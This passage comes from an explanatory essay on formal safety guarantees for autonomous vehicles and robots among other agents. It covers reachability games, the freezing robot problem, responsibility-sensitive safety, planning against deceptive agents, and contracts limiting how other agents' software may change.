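The worst-case circle also starts at zero and grows, and for the first 0.39 seconds it is smaller than the learned margin. Allowing for everything the other agents might do therefore takes little space for a slow robot that can stop almost at once, but a lot for a car that has to plan several seconds ahead.

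Engineers still need to know what type of agent is present. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a maximum speed of 2 metres per second for a pedestrian and 8 for someone riding a Segway. A car that misclassified the rider as a pedestrian would allow for 6 metres of movement in 3 seconds, when the rider could travel 24.

### Safety as a game

Staying out of every reachable position is more cautious than necessary, because the ego agent can react too. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability takes this into account by treating the encounter as a game in which the other agent tries to cause a collision and the ego agent tries to prevent one. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, give the example of two aircraft that have to stay five miles apart. In discrete time, the calculation goes like this:

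1. Describe each situation by a state x, which contains the positions and speeds of both agents. Let g(x) be the distance between them minus the required distance, so that g is negative when they are too close.
2. At each step, let the ego agent choose its control u first. The other agent sees u and then chooses its own control d. It can't foresee the ego agent's later choices.
3. Start at the end of the period, where V₀(x) = g(x), and work backwards. With k steps left, the value is

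V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_d V_{k−1}(next state) }.

4. The states with a negative value form the danger set, from which the other agent can force a violation. Everywhere else, the ego agent has a control that keeps it safe for the rest of the period.

Suppose a robot has to stay at least 1 metre from a pedestrian for 3 seconds. The robot can move at 1 metre per second and the pedestrian at 2. If the robot planned to stand still whatever happened, it would need to start 7 metres away. In the game, it can back away when the pedestrian approaches, so the gap closes by at most 1 metre per second and a starting distance of 4 metres is enough. But if the game has no time limit, the faster pedestrian always catches the robot. A guarantee for longer periods needs a weaker definition of safety, such as that the robot is never moving when someone touches it.

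Letting the other agent move second makes the guarantee robust to the contrary driver who reads the forecast and does the opposite. Some methods from control theory lack this property. Huriot and Sibai point out that a control barrier function for two agents depends on how both are currently moving, so an ego agent that can't communicate must either predict the other's motion or allow for every motion the other might make.

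The game is hard to compute. The standard method divides the states into a grid, and according to Hu and colleagues it has traditionally been impractical beyond five continuous variables. With 100 grid values per variable, five variables need 10¹⁰ cells. A car with five variables and a pedestrian with two need 10¹⁴, and each additional pedestrian multiplies the number by 10,000. Bansal and colleagues describe ways of splitting some problems into smaller ones, but *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still cites this growth as the reason the classical method is limited to small systems. Neural networks can approximate the solution for larger systems, but the approximation lacks the guarantee.

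### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described what they called the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, a cautious planner judges every way forward unsafe and the robot stops. In a crowd of one person per square metre, about 113 people could reach any given spot within 3 seconds, so a robot that allows for every move they could make has no safe place to go.

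Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect prediction would not be enough for a robot to navigate a dense crowd. Suppose the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk and treats those paths as fixed. As more people enter the area, their paths fill it, and the robot's best remaining route gets longer or disappears. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder can force it into a long detour. Yet people get through such crowds because others make room for them. Trautman therefore blames the assumption that people will ignore the robot.

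Trautman first used video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich to test a planner that expects people to make room. In each of ten runs, the planner had the same start and goal as a person who had walked through the crowd. The table shows averages in pixels, calculated from the individual runs. A person's shoulders are roughly 13 pixels wide.

| | Path length | Smallest distance to anyone |
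|---|---|---|
| The real pedestrian | 378 | 20.9 |
| Planner that expects cooperation | 370 | 22.6 |
| Planner that doesn't | 403 | 28.3 |

The planner that didn't expect cooperation usually went around the crowd. It kept the largest average distance from people, but it also had the closest approach, at 8 pixels. The recorded people couldn't react to the robot, so the test showed only whether a planner would anticipate the gap that opened for someone else.

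Trautman, Ma and colleagues' *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* reports a later trial with a real robot in a Caltech cafeteria. The robot had to cross 6 metres of lunchtime crowd, and it completed 488 runs out of about 800 attempts. At nearly one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as a human with a remote control. The planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot for emergencies, and their presence probably influenced the crowd.

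These experiments don't measure how much full worst-case planning hurts performance, because the planner without cooperation considered only each person's most likely path. That made it much less cautious than a planner that avoids every position a person could reach. Hu and colleagues tested something closer to full worst-case planning in a simulated road crossing. Their worst-case policy, approximated with a neural network, failed to complete the crossing within 10 seconds in 54% to 85% of runs, depending on how the pedestrian behaved.

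Expecting people to cooperate solves the freezing problem, but it requires the robot to predict their behavior again. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats the conclusion that a robot needs a model of how people and robots jointly avoid each other. Such a model can be wrong about a particular person, and people may stop making room once they learn that the robot will always stop. Trautman's planner does correct itself when someone doesn't give way, and Trautman rejects models in which everyone yields to the robot, because they would make it aggressive and potentially dangerous.

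### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Traffic rules offer a compromise. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the observation that a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't prevent them from hitting it. They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident. Their model, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

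- Don't hit anyone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the minimum distance to the car in front is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The rear car may accelerate by up to a during its response time ρ and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B.

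Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The formula then gives a minimum distance of 40.4 metres. If the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car has to brake within half a second, which leaves just enough room to stop even if the front car brakes as hard as permitted. The rear car does not need to predict whether the front car will brake, so the front car's maker can retrain its software without affecting the proof.

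The proof does depend on B. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the required distance is 45.4 metres, and a rear car keeping the minimum distance for 8 may be 5 metres short. To allow for braking of any strength, the rear car would have to treat the front car as a stationary object and keep 65.4 metres away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these limits, and they show that no accidents would happen if everyone kept to the limits and responded properly.

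They also don't rely on driving records, because showing that a car causes fewer than one death per billion hours would take around 30 billion miles of driving, and changing a single line of code would require starting again. Simulation doesn't avoid the problem, because it is subject to policy-induced shift. A simulator that is accurate for one driving policy may be wrong for the next, since the new policy could confuse human drivers in ways nobody modelled.

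The main weakness of RSS is that it places duties on people who haven't agreed to them. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the proof requires all traffic participants, not just the ego car, to satisfy certain constraints. Hu and colleagues count RSS among the methods whose assumptions about others stay fixed throughout the safety analysis, as if the car would learn nothing more during the encounter. In their view, this often makes a car too cautious and, in extreme cases, can lead to catastrophic failures. Another company's software could also learn to exploit the rule by cutting in, since a car that must restore a 40-metre gap will slow down each time.

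*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a related method that calculates reachable areas but leaves out behaviour for which the other driver alone would be to blame. According to the paper, such methods can guarantee that a car won't cause a collision within the next one or two seconds.

Engineers can also combine rules with prediction. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which any software may drive the car as long as the car keeps the RSS distance. When it doesn't, a simple controller takes over and brakes as the rule requires. Bad predictions by that software make the ride less comfortable, but they can't invalidate the safety proof.

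### Allowing for deception

Hu and colleagues keep the worst-case game but let the ego agent use what it learns during the encounter. In their example, a car doesn't know whether the person ahead is a pedestrian or a Segway rider, and it updates the probability of each as the person moves. They make these probabilities part of the state x, so the person can mislead the car, for example by imitating a pedestrian before accelerating, and the car can move in ways that force the person to reveal which type they are.

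The method assumes the other agent may do anything that fits a type to which the car currently assigns a probability of at least ε. With ε = 20%, if the car assigns a 95% probability to a person being a pedestrian, the method assumes that person can't suddenly move like a Segway rider. Their behavior must first raise the probability that they are a Segway rider to at least 20%. If ε is 0, the method allows for every type at all times.

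The table shows results from 1,000 simulated encounters per setting, for a version small enough to solve accurately on a grid. In the column for the broken assumption, the other agent could act like types that the car gave a probability of only 5%.

| What the car allows for | Failures, assumption kept | Failures, assumption broken | Average time, assumption kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most likely type | 11% | 16.4% | 4.5 s |
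| Types that are likely now | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.2 s |
| Every type | 0% | 0% | 6.3 s |
| Deception, with ε = 20% | 0% | 3.3% | 4.7 s |

The method was as safe as full worst-case planning and almost as fast as the reckless planner, but only while the other agent kept to the assumption. In a larger version with 18 variables, which the researchers could solve only approximately, an adversary caused failures in 5.7% of runs when it kept to the assumption and 36.4% when it broke it.

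Nobody can promise to satisfy this assumption, because it depends on the car's predictions as well as the other agent's actions. The engineers have to choose ε by testing their predictor on a large data set. If another company then updates its software, its car may behave in a way to which the predictor assigns almost no probability, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

### Contracts between agents

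Two AI systems can do better if each tells the other what it will do. In an assume-guarantee contract, an agent promises certain behaviour as long as the other keeps its promise. RSS works like such a contract for all drivers. Trautman cites earlier work on robots that provably never collide because they all follow the same avoidance method.

Each agent's promise depends on the other's, but this circularity is harmless if each promises to comply at its next step provided the other has complied so far. If both start out in compliance, neither can be the first to break the contract.

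Suppose two delivery robots, each with a top speed of 2 metres per second, broadcast their paths for the next 3 seconds and promise to stay within 0.5 metres of them. Each can then plan around a tube of radius 0.5 metres instead of a circle of radius 6 metres, however much the other has learned. A robot can detect that the other has left its tube only after it happens. To be safe against this, it can add the distance the other could cover while it notices and stops. If noticing takes 0.1 seconds and stopping takes 0.5, that distance is 1.2 metres, so the robot plans with 1.7 metres plus its own stopping distance.

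This works because the worst case has to cover only 0.6 seconds. It also requires a robot that can stop safely, which a car on a motorway can't always do. It can't rely on broadcasts from pedestrians, because they don't send any.

### Limits on adaptation

A contract can also restrict how an agent changes. Such a restriction would supply assumptions that the earlier guarantees depend on but that an ego agent can't establish from its own records.

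| Promise | What it supplies | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| No updates while a guarantee runs | A fixed program, and a fixed reaction rule if it also has no memory | An auditor, or a security chip that reports which program is running |
| Notice before each update | The time of a possible change | Anyone who can compare program versions |
| Only small changes in behaviour | A limit on how much coverage can fall | An auditor with both versions |

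If the other company freezes its software, the bound κ on its reactions remains valid from one episode to the next, engineers can still reweight old encounters, and a margin's passing test result still holds.

But frozen software can still change its behaviour if it remembers earlier encounters or reads messages from other agents. A Bayesian predictor can allow for this, but the other methods work only if the company also promises to fix the memory or erase it regularly. Freezing software can also make it easier to attack. The program that beat KataGo trained against a frozen copy of it, and an attacker could likewise practise for six months against a car whose software is frozen for that long.

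Notice of an update is easier to give. With it, as with the version logs mentioned earlier, engineers know when to widen the margin and restart the monitor. They wouldn't know from the notice how large the change is, so the car would have to rely on physical limits or RSS distances until it had enough new records. The car would still be as exposed as before to an unannounced update.

If the other company promised that retraining would add at most 0.3 metres to any error, that bound would be the missing term ρ in the earlier rule for carrying a margin over to a new policy. The company could instead promise that no update would change the probability of any event by more than two percentage points. Coverage of 90% would then stay at or above 88% after one update but could fall to 80% after five, so the contract also needs to limit the total change between calibrations.

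The limit has to apply to behaviour, because a tiny change to the numbers inside a neural network can turn "wait" into "pull out" when the program is close to a threshold. Restricting how far training moves those numbers is easy for developers but doesn't prevent this. An auditor could run both versions through the same randomly chosen scenarios. If the difference stays within 0.3 metres in all of 300 independent scenarios, the auditor can be 95% confident that it exceeds 0.3 metres in fewer than 1% of such scenarios. This is weaker than the promise, which covers every encounter, and the test would almost certainly miss a program that changes its behaviour once in 100,000 encounters.

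Promises about physical behaviour are easier to enforce. A separate device could cap a car's braking at 8 metres per second squared whatever its software commands, and an inspector could test the device without understanding the software. However, the cap might cause a crash in an emergency. The device would matter most for an agent that gains when others mispredict it, because that agent has a reason to break any promise that depends on its restraint.
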